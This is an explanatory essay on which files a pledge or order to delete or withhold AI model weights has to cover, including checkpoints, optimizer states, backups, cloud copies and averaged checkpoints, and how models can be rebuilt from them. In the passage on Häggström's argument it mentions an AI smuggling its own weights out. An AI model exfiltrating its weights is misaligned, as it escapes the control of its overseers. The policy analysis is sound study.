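# Which artifacts a pledge to delete or not transfer AI model weights must cover

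## What does a promise to delete or withhold a model refer to?

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Together with the model's architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine with an input), they determine its outputs. Companies and governments sometimes promise to delete a model or never to give it to anyone else, and courts and regulators can order the same things. Developers keep a model in many files at once, some identical, some unfinished, some compressed or altered. If a promise covers the wrong files, whoever made it can keep a working model without breaking the promise.

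### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights of a language model are random numbers and its output is gibberish. Each training step begins with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a formula, the loss, scores how far those probabilities missed the token that really came next. Calculus then yields a gradient for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

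new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 2, a weight of 0.5000 becomes 0.4998. A large run repeats this step with new batches of data many thousands of times, and by the end the weights produce fluent text, though no person chose any of them. Most training programs also keep running statistics of each weight's recent gradients, called the optimizer state, to refine these updates. The optimizer state isn't used to answer a user's question, but a program needs it to resume an interrupted run smoothly.

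A model's weights are stored in an ordinary computer file or a folder of them. A copy contains exactly the same numbers, behaves the same way on the same software, and has no mark showing that it is a copy. Making one requires no training data or expertise.

Training a model also takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, while a few GPUs can run the finished model. For example, the *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* for the vLLM serving software gives a command that runs Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral, on one server with eight chips.

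### A model with a trillion parameters

As a running example, suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which many of the weights sit in separate sub-networks and a small routing component picks a few of these for each token, so only 50 billion parameters are active at a time. Real models come close to this. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active.

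At 2 bytes per parameter, the hypothetical model takes up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a single consumer drive. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, about the size of a trillion parameters at one byte each. Each token uses only a twentieth of the weights, but the file has to hold all of them because the router may select any sub-network for the next token.

The cost of training depends on the active parameters instead. A common rule of thumb counts 6 operations per active parameter per token: 2 to compute the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about 4 to compute the gradients. That makes

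6 × (50 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^24 operations.

The same rule gives roughly 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2. The hypothetical run would last about 13 days on 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link would move the finished file in under half an hour. The training figure is, if anything, low, because it leaves out failed runs, experiments and any further training after the main run.

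### One name, several files

The most familiar of the other files is the checkpoint, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a snapshot of the parameters at a specific point during training or fine-tuning. Developers also use the word for finished models, and they often save the optimizer state alongside the parameters.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on far less data. The original is called the base model, and the complete model that results is a fine-tuned variant. The Kimi K2 release included Kimi-K2-Base, for users to fine-tune themselves, and Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had further training for chat and agentic work. A later update had new weights, was better at coding and accepted longer inputs. "Kimi K2" therefore refers to at least three full sets of weights, and the recipient of an order to delete "Kimi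 K2" would have to guess whether it covered one or all of them.

A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits. Mistral offers its smaller model, Mistral Small 4, as an 8-bit checkpoint for the best accuracy and as a 4-bit checkpoint that runs faster and uses less memory. It warns that the 4-bit checkpoint performs worse on long inputs. Storing four bits per weight would shrink the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to about 0.5 TB.

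Two further kinds of file are of little use alone. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a base model behaves; the common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A delta, or patch, records only what changed between two versions of a model, so anyone with the old version and the delta can produce the new one. Some released files don't fit these categories. Mistral also publishes an add-on for Mistral Small 4 that speeds up text generation by proposing tokens ahead of the main model. The add-on is neither a copy of the model nor an adapter in the usual sense, so anyone drafting a clause would have to decide how to treat it.

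All of these are artifacts. An artifact is any object, on disk or in a computer's memory, that results from training, adapting or serving a model. The covered artifacts of a promise or order are the ones it applies to.

### Deleting and not transferring

A deletion pledge requires the holder to keep no covered artifact, while a non-transfer pledge only bars the holder from letting one reach another party, so the holder may go on using the model and even sell its outputs. This permission depends on the difference between handing over weights and running a query service. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses European data protection, explains that someone with the weights can run any number of queries and inspect the model's internals, whereas a customer of a service gets a limited number of outputs and must estimate everything else from them. The paper also counts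 weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, whether the provider published them openly or shared them with one known partner. A single transfer can therefore break a non-transfer pledge permanently. If weights have gone only to a limited group, Barnett thinks authorities might still stop further spread, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made more copies.

States could pledge to each other to delete a model or to withhold it. *The Closing Window* concerns a future in which governments want certain models gone or never built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a measure closer to non-transfer, in which a model's weights stay in a few physical locations, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that another party could monitor all use of the model. A developer that pledges not to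 transfer weights may be promising only that it won't hand them over, or it may be promising that no one else will obtain them, in which case a theft would also break the pledge. Developers may not be able to keep the stricter promise yet because, according to the same paper, security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years.

Courts and regulators order companies to delete models, for instance when a company built one with data it had no right to use. Under a contract, a cloud provider that hosts a model, a customer that licenses one, or an outside auditor may also promise to return or destroy what it received. An auditor could receive many things. For example, Brundage and colleagues list model weights among the kinds of access a company might grant auditors, and separately list "model families and lineage", which includes variants of different sizes and fine-tuning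 levels along with their checkpoint histories. If an auditor promised to destroy "the weights", it might be unclear whether the promise covered those histories.

A developer can also promise to preserve a model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced in November 2025, commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This applies even after a model is retired. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, also from Anthropic, describes that model's retirement on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic still keeps its weights. A preservation promise is much easier to keep than a deletion pledge because one surviving copy is enough to fulfil it, while that same copy would break a deletion pledge however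 many others the holder had erased.

Promises to preserve a model and promises to delete it also differ in how they treat degraded copies. An archivist who kept only a crude 4-bit copy might have failed to preserve the model, but a company ordered to delete the model could hardly justify keeping that copy by saying it was slightly worse than the original.

A developer can face demands both to keep a model's weights and to delete them. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines Anthropic discovering, some time after releasing a model, that it has extremely dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons. He argues that if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights would be reckless, because outsiders might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. Anthropic should then break its commitment to preserve them, and since he finds the scenario plausible, he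 concludes that the company should not have made the commitment. A reader replied that researchers could study such a model for a while in an offline, maximum-security facility, with a fixed date for its permanent deletion. Such an exception would meet much of the objection, but Anthropic published its commitment without one.

### Getting a model back

Deleting a model achieves little if its holder can easily rebuild it from what remains. Recovery effort is the computation, data and time needed to turn an artifact into a model as capable as the original, as a share of what the original training took. For an exact backup, it is practically zero. If an artifact left 1% of the computation still to do, rebuilding the trillion-parameter model would take 4.5 × 10^22 more operations, or about three hours on the 10,000 chips assumed above. A holder who kept nothing would need the full 100%, at least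 on the day of deletion.

That ceiling falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end of that very wide range, a developer could match the hypothetical model from scratch after two years with a ninth of the original computation, about 5 × 10^23 operations. So a deletion pledge that aims to keep a capability from someone mostly delays them, and an artifact matters to the extent that it would shorten that delay. Computation can also be the wrong measure, since a company with plenty of chips that has had to destroy its training data may find the data much harder to replace than the computation.

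"Getting the model back" can mean recovering the same bits or recovering the same capability. Engineers check for the same bits with a hash, a short string computed from a file, which for practical purposes changes whenever any bit of the file does. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing the effect of particular training data from language models, uses hashes as fixed identifiers for the final model and its optimizer state. However, a hash doesn't measure capability. If a developer retrained the trillion-parameter model from a different random start, nearly all of its numbers would be different, but it might do equally well on every test. A quantized copy also fails the hash check while keeping most of the original's capability.

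The relevant meaning depends on why someone wanted the model deleted or withheld. A government that fears what a model can do has no reason to care whether another model has the same weights. The specific weights matter more in data protection, where the concern is what they reveal about people in the training data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* therefore treats a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment. A licensor usually objects to copies of its own model, and would have a weaker complaint against a former customer that independently trained an equally good one.

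### Too narrow, too broad

Suppose an order requires a company to delete "the weights of the model now in service", and the company deletes only those weights. It may still have the base model, a checkpoint from an hour before the end of training, and a 4-bit copy made to reduce serving costs. Each has a different hash from the deleted file, and at least two of them would perform most of the same tasks with little or no further effort. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, but even an inspector who could verify deletion perfectly would find no violation here, because the order didn't cover those files.

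Expanding the pledge to "the model and everything derived from it" would make it too broad. Read literally, that wording covers every answer the model ever gave, the documents people wrote with its help, the safety tests that may have prompted the deletion order, and the interviews that Anthropic conducts with models before retiring them and keeps alongside the weights. It would also cover a collection like the one published with *Unlearning at Scale*, which contains logs, file sizes and hashes but leaves out the large model weights. Nobody can run a model from such a collection, and destroying it would remove the best evidence of which files the order was about.

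An equally broad non-transfer pledge could stop a developer from renting a cloud provider's servers or giving an auditor the access that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Stating a pledge's purpose does not by itself settle which artifacts it covers. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into a directly harmful one. A pledge built on that definition might cover a base model that had never done anything alarming, and variants that its developer had fine-tuned to be safe.

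## Where do identical copies of a model accumulate?

An order that identifies a single file by its hash may still apply to thousands of copies. Developers make these copies for ordinary reasons, such as answering users quickly or protecting against disk failure, and some can remain after a deletion even if no one meant to keep the model. The table gives an invented but plausible count for the trillion-parameter model once it is in service.

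| Where the copies are | Full copies | Who can erase them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage attached to the training cluster | 1 | Developer |
| Storage in the developer's five serving data centres | 5 | Developer |
| Memory of the serving chips | 1,000 | Developer |
| Local drives of the serving machines | 1,000 | Developer |
| A cloud partner's storage in ten regions | 10 | Cloud partner |
| An outside evaluator's machines | 1 | Evaluator |
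| Twelve months of backups | 12 | Developer, unless the backups are locked |

### Training and serving

Copies begin to accumulate during training. To use thousands of chips at once, a training program usually gives each group of chips its own copy of the weights and its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical after each step. If it took 250 chips to hold the trillion-parameter model with its gradients and optimizer state, a run on 10,000 chips would end with 40 copies in memory. Some programs spread each copy over more chips to save memory, which lowers the number of copies.

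Barnett also notes, without giving a figure, that ordinary training puts many copies of a model on separate chips and that developers save numerous checkpoints along the way. He uses this to argue that a state might be unable to convince its rivals that it had deleted a model, even if it had. A developer that sincerely wants to comply has an easier task, because it only has to find its own copies.

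The developer sends the finished file to each data centre that will answer users, where machines load it into their chips' memory. On chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, one copy of the 2 TB file needs at least 15 chips, or in practice two eight-chip servers, so a fleet of 16,000 chips would hold 1,000 copies. Each chip holds only a piece of the model, so a clause that defines a copy as a complete file might not cover any of the copies in memory. Those copies disappear when the machines lose power, but the machines often also store the file on their own drives so that they can restart without fetching 2 TB over the network.

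Developers have good commercial reasons to remove serving copies once a newer model arrives. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, but that preserving their weights is a low-cost step. When a model leaves service, developers therefore tend to remove its many serving copies and keep the few in storage.

Retiring a model may not remove the copies that serve users. After Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3, it kept offering the model to all paying claude.ai users and to developers who asked for access. A pledge to delete a model "on retirement" would need to specify whether retirement means the announcement or the day the last server stops running the model.

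### Copies that other organisations hold

Many developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers query models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each Region (a geographic cluster of data centres). After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's inference and training software in those accounts, which the developer cannot access. The documentation refers to software, but the copy presumably includes the model's weights, since Bedrock needs them to run the model.

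A model that AWS served from ten Regions would be stored in ten accounts that its developer couldn't access. A developer under a deletion order would have to ask AWS to erase those copies. If the order covered only copies in the developer's possession, it might not apply to them.

Customers can create more copies. AWS's *Security, privacy, and responsible AI* explains that a customer who tunes a model on Bedrock gets a private copy of it. By default, this custom model is available only in the account and Region where the customer created it, but the customer can share it with other accounts (AWS, *Share a model for another account to use*). Owners and recipients can then use a web console to copy it into other Regions (AWS, *Copy a model to a Region*). For customised versions of Amazon's image generator, Nova Canvas, AWS's *Supported Regions and models for model copy* lists destinations in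 South Korea, Ireland and Virginia. For another Amazon model, Nova Lite, the list includes at least four Asian Regions. If an order covered a customised model, the company would have to check every account and Region that its staff had used.

Copies can also accumulate when teams within one company use separate accounts. AWS's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (2025) describes businesses in which a research team stores the weights in its own account and a hosting team deploys them from another. If the hosting team deleted everything in its account, the research team's copy would remain.

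Some developers have limited who receives their weights. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Under that policy, both companies could still hold complete copies.

Outside evaluators do not always need a copy of the weights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access to a model. Where appropriate, this includes access to gradients and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. A developer can provide all of this on its own machines. If it sends the weights instead, the evaluator's computers and backups must also be searched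 for copies. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but a copy can easily remain for years afterward if nobody has a duty to delete it.

No one can count the copies of published weights, such as those of Kimi K2. A developer's promise to delete its own copies would have little effect on who could run the model.

### Backups, snapshots and crash dumps

A company can erase a model from every working machine and still have a copy in last month's backup. Backups exist to restore data lost to an accident, a broken disk or an attack, and the company can use them in the same way to restore a model it deleted under a court order.

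Organisations usually keep backups on a retention schedule, for instance daily ones for 30 days and monthly ones for a year. Suppose a developer with that schedule deleted the trillion-parameter model on 1 March. The monthly backup from late February would preserve it until the following February. To meet a 30-day deadline, the developer would have to remove the file from its backups early.

Copies of model weights in backups may be hard to delete by design. Ransomware attackers encrypt or wipe a victim's files and demand payment, so companies lock some backups to stop anyone, including their own administrators, from changing or deleting them before a set date. Deleting a single file before that date might require destroying the drives or encryption keys for the whole backup. A company may therefore be unable to comply with a pledge that requires immediate deletion everywhere.

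A backup can also bring the deleted model back into use until the backup expires. If a storage system failed in April, an engineer might restore a whole folder from the February backup and put the model back on a working machine. This might go unnoticed unless someone had a list of files to delete again. A clause that forbids holding the model after a certain date would cover the restored file, but one that only requires deletion by that date wouldn't clearly do so.

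A snapshot records a disk's contents at one moment. Storage systems typically create one by leaving the existing data in place and noting where it is. If a user later deletes a file, its name disappears from the folder, but its data stays until the last snapshot that refers to it expires. Backup software often saves space similarly, by storing unchanged data only once. The twelve monthly backups in the table might therefore contain one physical copy and twelve references to it, and the date that matters for a deletion pledge is when the last reference expires.

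Crash dumps are easy to overlook because nobody intends to save a model in them. When a program crashes, the computer may write the contents of its memory to disk so that engineers can find the fault. If the program was running a model, the dump can include the weights, or the part of them that machine held, under a filename that doesn't indicate they are there.

An encrypted backup is useless without its key, so whether it counts as a copy depends on whether anyone can still get the key. RAND, a US research organisation, studied how to protect model weights from theft (RAND 2024). The strictest of its five security levels includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key. Destroying the key under such a policy would leave only unreadable data, but if a company kept spare keys, the backup would still be a working copy.

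### Duties to know where the copies are

A developer can't delete copies it has lost track of. One objective of the EU Code's safety and security chapter is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The Code calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location where the parameters are stored, though signatories may use another method that achieves the same objective. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

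Such a registry would be a good starting point for a deletion, but it has gaps. It covers only "unreleased" parameters, which presumably means those the public can't download, including those of models offered only through a paid service. Because it lists storage, it may leave out chip memory. The European Commission covers memory in a separate measure, which has signatories decrypt parameters only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A crash dump that wrote decrypted weights to disk would defeat that measure and probably wouldn't appear in the registry.

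The bigger gap is that the Code exempts a model from all its security commitments once at least one publicly downloadable model is more capable. That makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief would gain little. But someone may want a model deleted because of the data it was trained on, and that reason is just as strong after better models appear. A developer could stop updating its registry for an outdated model, and a court could order the model's deletion two years later. The commitments also end when the developer has "securely deleted" the parameters, a phrase the Code's glossary doesn't define.

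The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes a principle listed in Cobweb's *A Guide to the Government's Code of Practice* as "Identify, track and protect your assets". After a consultation, the government added another principle on the end of a model's life. The UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* explains that this principle covers both transferring ownership of a model and decommissioning it. An inventory of copies matters most for a pledge at those two moments.

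Copies are easier to track when they are kept in fewer places. RAND advises developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access, and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. It interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and national security officials, who disagreed sharply about the most demanding security levels but largely agreed about the lower ones, where this advice first appears. RAND also warns that one additional, less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection; one missed copy can likewise undo a deletion.

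Developers can centralise copies only so far, because a commercial model must be available at all hours and serving everyone from one site would risk an outage for everyone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models against the most capable states. The facilities' limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. For most commercial models, keeping a reliable inventory of many copies is more realistic than having only a few.

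### Duties and promises to keep copies

Some copies survive because their holder isn't allowed to delete them. In the United States, an organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion. Courts can also order preservation. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

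That order concerned model outputs, but weights can be evidence too. A publisher might want to test whether a particular model reproduces its articles, which it can't do once the developer has erased the model. If a court required a company to keep a model and a regulator required the company to delete it, the company would have to get one of the orders changed, perhaps to allow a single copy to be kept in sealed custody until the lawsuit ended.

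The EU Code's retention periods apply to documentation, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, which signatories keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They could do that without keeping any weights.

Anthropic's preservation commitment of November 2025, by contrast, does require the company to keep weights. It refers only to "the weights" of the models it covers and doesn't mention optimizer states, the number of copies or where to store them. Under its original terms, Anthropic could not have obeyed an order to delete a released model without breaking the commitment. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a document on the character and values the company wants its models to have, later restated the commitment with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. A court order would fit that exception, but a voluntary deletion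 pledge to another company might not, unless the circumstances were extreme in some other way.

The commitment could also conflict with a non-transfer pledge. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi points out that a promise to preserve weights for the company's lifetime leaves the models at risk if the company fails, and suggests that Anthropic commit to having others take over preservation. Anthropic would then have to transfer the weights to whoever took over.

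## Can the model be rebuilt from checkpoints, optimizer states or training logs?

A developer that has erased every serving copy and backup of the finished weights may still hold hundreds of intermediate files from training. Some of these contain the whole model, even though they aren't labeled as model weights, while others are of little use on their own.

### What a saved training state contains

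Hardware fails often enough in a large training run that developers regularly save everything they need to resume from that point. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a 400-billion-parameter model from the US developer Arcee AI, describes recurring chip faults on a 2,048-chip cluster and software designed for fast restarts.

What a save has to contain depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most language models have used Adam or its close variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

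m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × gradient

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

Apart from some small corrections, Adam then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. The average m shows the direction in which recent gradients have consistently pushed the weight, and v shows how large those gradients have been. Dividing by √v keeps weights with large gradients from moving much further than the others.

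Most training programs also keep each weight at two precisions. The chips compute with 16-bit working weights because these are faster and take less memory, but 16 bits are too coarse to accumulate small updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the closest number below 0.5 is about 0.498, so rounding would undo an update from 0.5 to 0.4998. The program therefore applies updates to a 32-bit copy, the master weights, and rounds that copy to get new working weights after each step.

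For the trillion-parameter example, a full save under Adam looks like this:

| Part of the saved state | Bytes per parameter | Size for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients (m) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients (v) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into chip memory, counts 16 bytes per parameter because it includes 2 bytes for gradients. Training programs recompute gradients at every step and don't need to save them.

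The master weights are a more precise copy of the model than the working weights used to serve users. Rounding the master weights to 16 bits reproduces the working weights, so a developer who kept the master weights could delete the 2 TB file of working weights and recreate it later.

Engineers disagree about whether "optimizer states" include the 32-bit master copy of the weights. *ZeRO* counts it among them, while *M+Adam* (2026) lists master weights and optimizer states in separate columns. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) uses the term both ways in one sentence, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists the two separately, then puts both under a single symbol. If an order to delete "the weights" let the company keep its "optimizer states" for research, the company could keep a 4 TB copy of the model and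 justify it with *ZeRO*'s definition.

A holder with only the 8 TB of running averages would essentially have to train the model again, because the averages mostly reflect recent gradients. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95 when it trained its 120-billion-parameter model. With those settings, 100 further steps shrink a gradient's contribution to 0.003% of its initial size in m and 0.6% in v. The run took about a million steps, so the final averages describe little more than the last hundred. They record the size and direction of recent gradients for each weight, but not the weight's value. Since gradients depend on the weights, the averages may still reveal something about the model.

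Someone with the weights but not the averages is in a much better position, because the program can start the averages from zero and rebuild them from new gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training runs already begin with a warmup, typically 1–5% of the steps, during which a very low learning rate gives v time to become reliable. Resuming without the averages therefore takes only a little extra training, though it won't reproduce the original run exactly, so a pledge that covered the averages but not the weights would achieve almost nothing.

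Newer optimizers change these sizes. Muon keeps one running average instead of two for the two-dimensional weight matrices that make up most of a language model, while AdamW handles the other weights, as in the experiments in *Physical Muon* (2026). Arcee AI used Muon for Trinity Large's hidden layers and AdamW for the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. With 32-bit values as before, Muon needs about 10 bytes per parameter, so the example's saved state would shrink from 14 TB to slightly more than 10 TB. This is an estimate; Arcee AI's report gives no byte count. One version of M+Adam keeps three running averages at 2 bytes each per parameter and master weights at only 1 byte, so the model makes up a seventh of the total.

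A definition that relied on Adam's two averages, or assumed that master weights always take 4 bytes each, would soon be out of date. But in all of these designs, the checkpoint includes the weights at some precision, which makes it a copy of the model.

A saved state, like the copies in the memory of serving chips, may be split into pieces. Arcee AI spread Trinity Large's state over groups of 128 chips. If each chip in a group wrote its own file, the example's 14 TB would become 128 files of about 109 GB each, none of which would contain a working model.

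### Finishing the run from an earlier snapshot

A developer that deletes the final checkpoint may still have earlier ones. Nvidia saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps (about 25 billion tokens) during the Nemotron 3 Super run, or roughly 1,000 checkpoints over 25 trillion tokens. At the same spacing, the trillion-parameter run would produce 600 checkpoints. They would take up 1,200 TB as working weights alone and 8,400 TB as full training states, so many developers would presumably delete some of them.

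If a holder kept a snapshot from a fraction f of the way through, the computation left is (1 − f) times the original. At 90% of the tokens, the example has 1.5 trillion to go:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^23 operations,

or about 31 hours on the 10,000 chips that needed 13 days for the whole run.

That figure covers only the base model. Unless the holder also kept a patch from post-training, turning the base model into a product also takes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. Post-training used to be small compared with pretraining. *MiniCPM* (2024), on a family of small Chinese models, reports about 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning after about a trillion of pretraining. Nvidia followed fine-tuning with three stages of reinforcement learning, so the same proportion would probably understate the work today.

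The last tenth of the data may also be harder to replace than an average tenth. Nvidia switched to a mix of mostly high-quality sources after 80% of the tokens, and Arcee AI shifted towards code, mathematics and science as its runs went on. A holder that kept the snapshot but had to destroy this data could still finish the run on other text, though the results would be hard to predict.

### Why the learning rate matters

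The compute a holder needs to finish training a snapshot also depends on the learning rate when the developer saved it. A high rate lets the model learn quickly, but each step overshoots, so the weights jitter around good values without settling. Developers therefore lower the rate towards the end of training, a stage called decay or annealing, and the model's scores improve as the jitter shrinks.

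For years the usual method was a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along a smooth curve from shortly after the start to a planned final step. The curve depends on the total length of the run, so a checkpoint from the middle has a learning rate set for a run of that length. *MiniCPM* popularised an alternative, warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. MiniCPM's developers trained at a constant rate for about a trillion tokens, then halved the rate every 5,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. At that pace, reducing the rate to a sixteenth would take 80 billion tokens, about 8% of the number used in the constant stage.

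*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this schedule the emerging standard for pretraining, with the learning rate decaying over the last 10–20% of steps. Nvidia lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak over the final 5 trillion of Nemotron 3 Super's 25 trillion training tokens.

Because the learning rate is constant during the stable stage, any checkpoint saved then can be trained into a finished model. Researchers use this to get several models from one run. To train small models on half and on twice their standard amount of data, *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) resumed the standard run from a step still at the peak rate and lowered the rate over the last 10% of each model's own steps.

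The same approach would work on a snapshot that survived a deletion. If a developer kept one from halfway through the example run, matching the original model would take the remaining 50% of the computation. But training it on another 0.75 trillion tokens while decaying the learning rate would take only 2.25 × 10^23 operations, 5% of the original computation, and produce a finished model trained on about 8 trillion tokens. That model would be weaker than the original but might still be strong enough to worry a government that wanted the original deleted. Estimating only the computation needed to regain full capability can therefore make an old snapshot look safer than it is.

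Arcee AI released Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a checkpoint of Trinity Large taken 10 trillion tokens into its 17-trillion-token pretraining run, before any learning-rate decay and without instruction data. Finishing the run by the original recipe would take another 7 trillion tokens, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, 41% of the pretraining total. But Lucas Atkins, the company's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that the checkpoint was "already one of the best performing base models in the world". He was promoting his own product, and Arcee AI calls the full 17-trillion-token version its best pretraining checkpoint.

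Arcee AI pretrained the smaller Trinity Mini on 10 trillion tokens, and *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* is a checkpoint saved at 8.8 trillion, just before learning-rate decay began. According to its model card, it isn't suitable for chat or general use without further fine-tuning. An evaluator who tested such a checkpoint might easily underrate it, even though only 12% of the pretraining tokens remained.

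### Averaging several checkpoints

A holder with several checkpoints from one run may not need the decay. Averaging the checkpoints' weights cancels much of the jitter and often gives a model that scores better than any single checkpoint.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explain why this resembles decay. Take three successive checkpoints. If the first is A, and training subtracts g₁ and then g₂ from its weights, the other two are A − g₁ and A − g₁ − g₂. The average of all three is

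A − (2/3)g₁ − (1/3)g₂.

When checkpoints are combined, later changes to the weights count for less, as they would have if the learning rate had been falling. Researchers can imitate any steadily falling schedule by choosing how much each checkpoint contributes. The match is approximate because training at a lower rate would have produced slightly different gradients.

In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoint averaging at ByteDance on conventional models of up to 70 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 200 billion. Averaging checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate stage of training raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 54.3 to 61.6, and a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 31.1 to 36.6.

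They also compared averaging checkpoints with actually decaying the learning rate. Starting from a checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model at 1.4 trillion tokens, they ran two continuations of 250 billion tokens each, one at a constant learning rate and one with decay. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints performed much better than the decayed model early on and about as well later.

The number of surviving checkpoints made only a modest difference. At the end of training, a model averaged from three checkpoints scored nearly 1 point lower than one averaged from 15, and most experiments used 10. Spacing mattered more early in the run, when the weights were still changing fast and averaging widely spaced checkpoints gave a worse result than not averaging. Averaging also did little for checkpoints from the end of a learning-rate decay, when the weights had already settled.

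Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, found that averaging checkpoints worked slightly better than decaying the learning rate. They took a 16-billion-parameter model that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then trained it on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data using each method in a separate branch. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks and the best decayed model 62.67. They tried several averaging windows and reported the best checkpoint from each method, which may account for part of the gap. Both branches used the extra 400 billion tokens, so the experiment shows that averaging can replace the decay but doesn't show that it can replace the data that usually comes with it.

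Nvidia's results are more mixed. During Nemotron 3 Super's constant-rate stage, the best of three averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2–4 points across 12 benchmarks. On a smaller, 30-billion-parameter design, averaging that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens beat the real decay, but averaging showed no advantage over decays of 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens. Averaging therefore seems to be a good substitute for a short decay, but a less certain one for a long decay. *Extra-Merge* (2026), which tries to improve on these methods, uses plain averaging as its standard baseline.

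Developers have good reasons to keep the checkpoints they would need to rebuild a model. Nvidia estimates that judging progress from averaged checkpoints, instead of separate decay runs, could save about 16% of the computation for a schedule like its own. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the full checkpoint history takes extra storage but call this a minor fraction of a typical pretraining budget.

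Some released models were built from a base model that was itself an average of checkpoints. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ant Group's Ling 2.0 family, which includes a model with 1 trillion parameters. Its developers never lowered the learning rate during pretraining, and they made the base model by averaging 32 good checkpoints selected from the final stage. For Nemotron 3 Super's post-training, Nvidia chose a base model that averaged checkpoints from the last 500 billion tokens, or about 20 checkpoints at its usual spacing.

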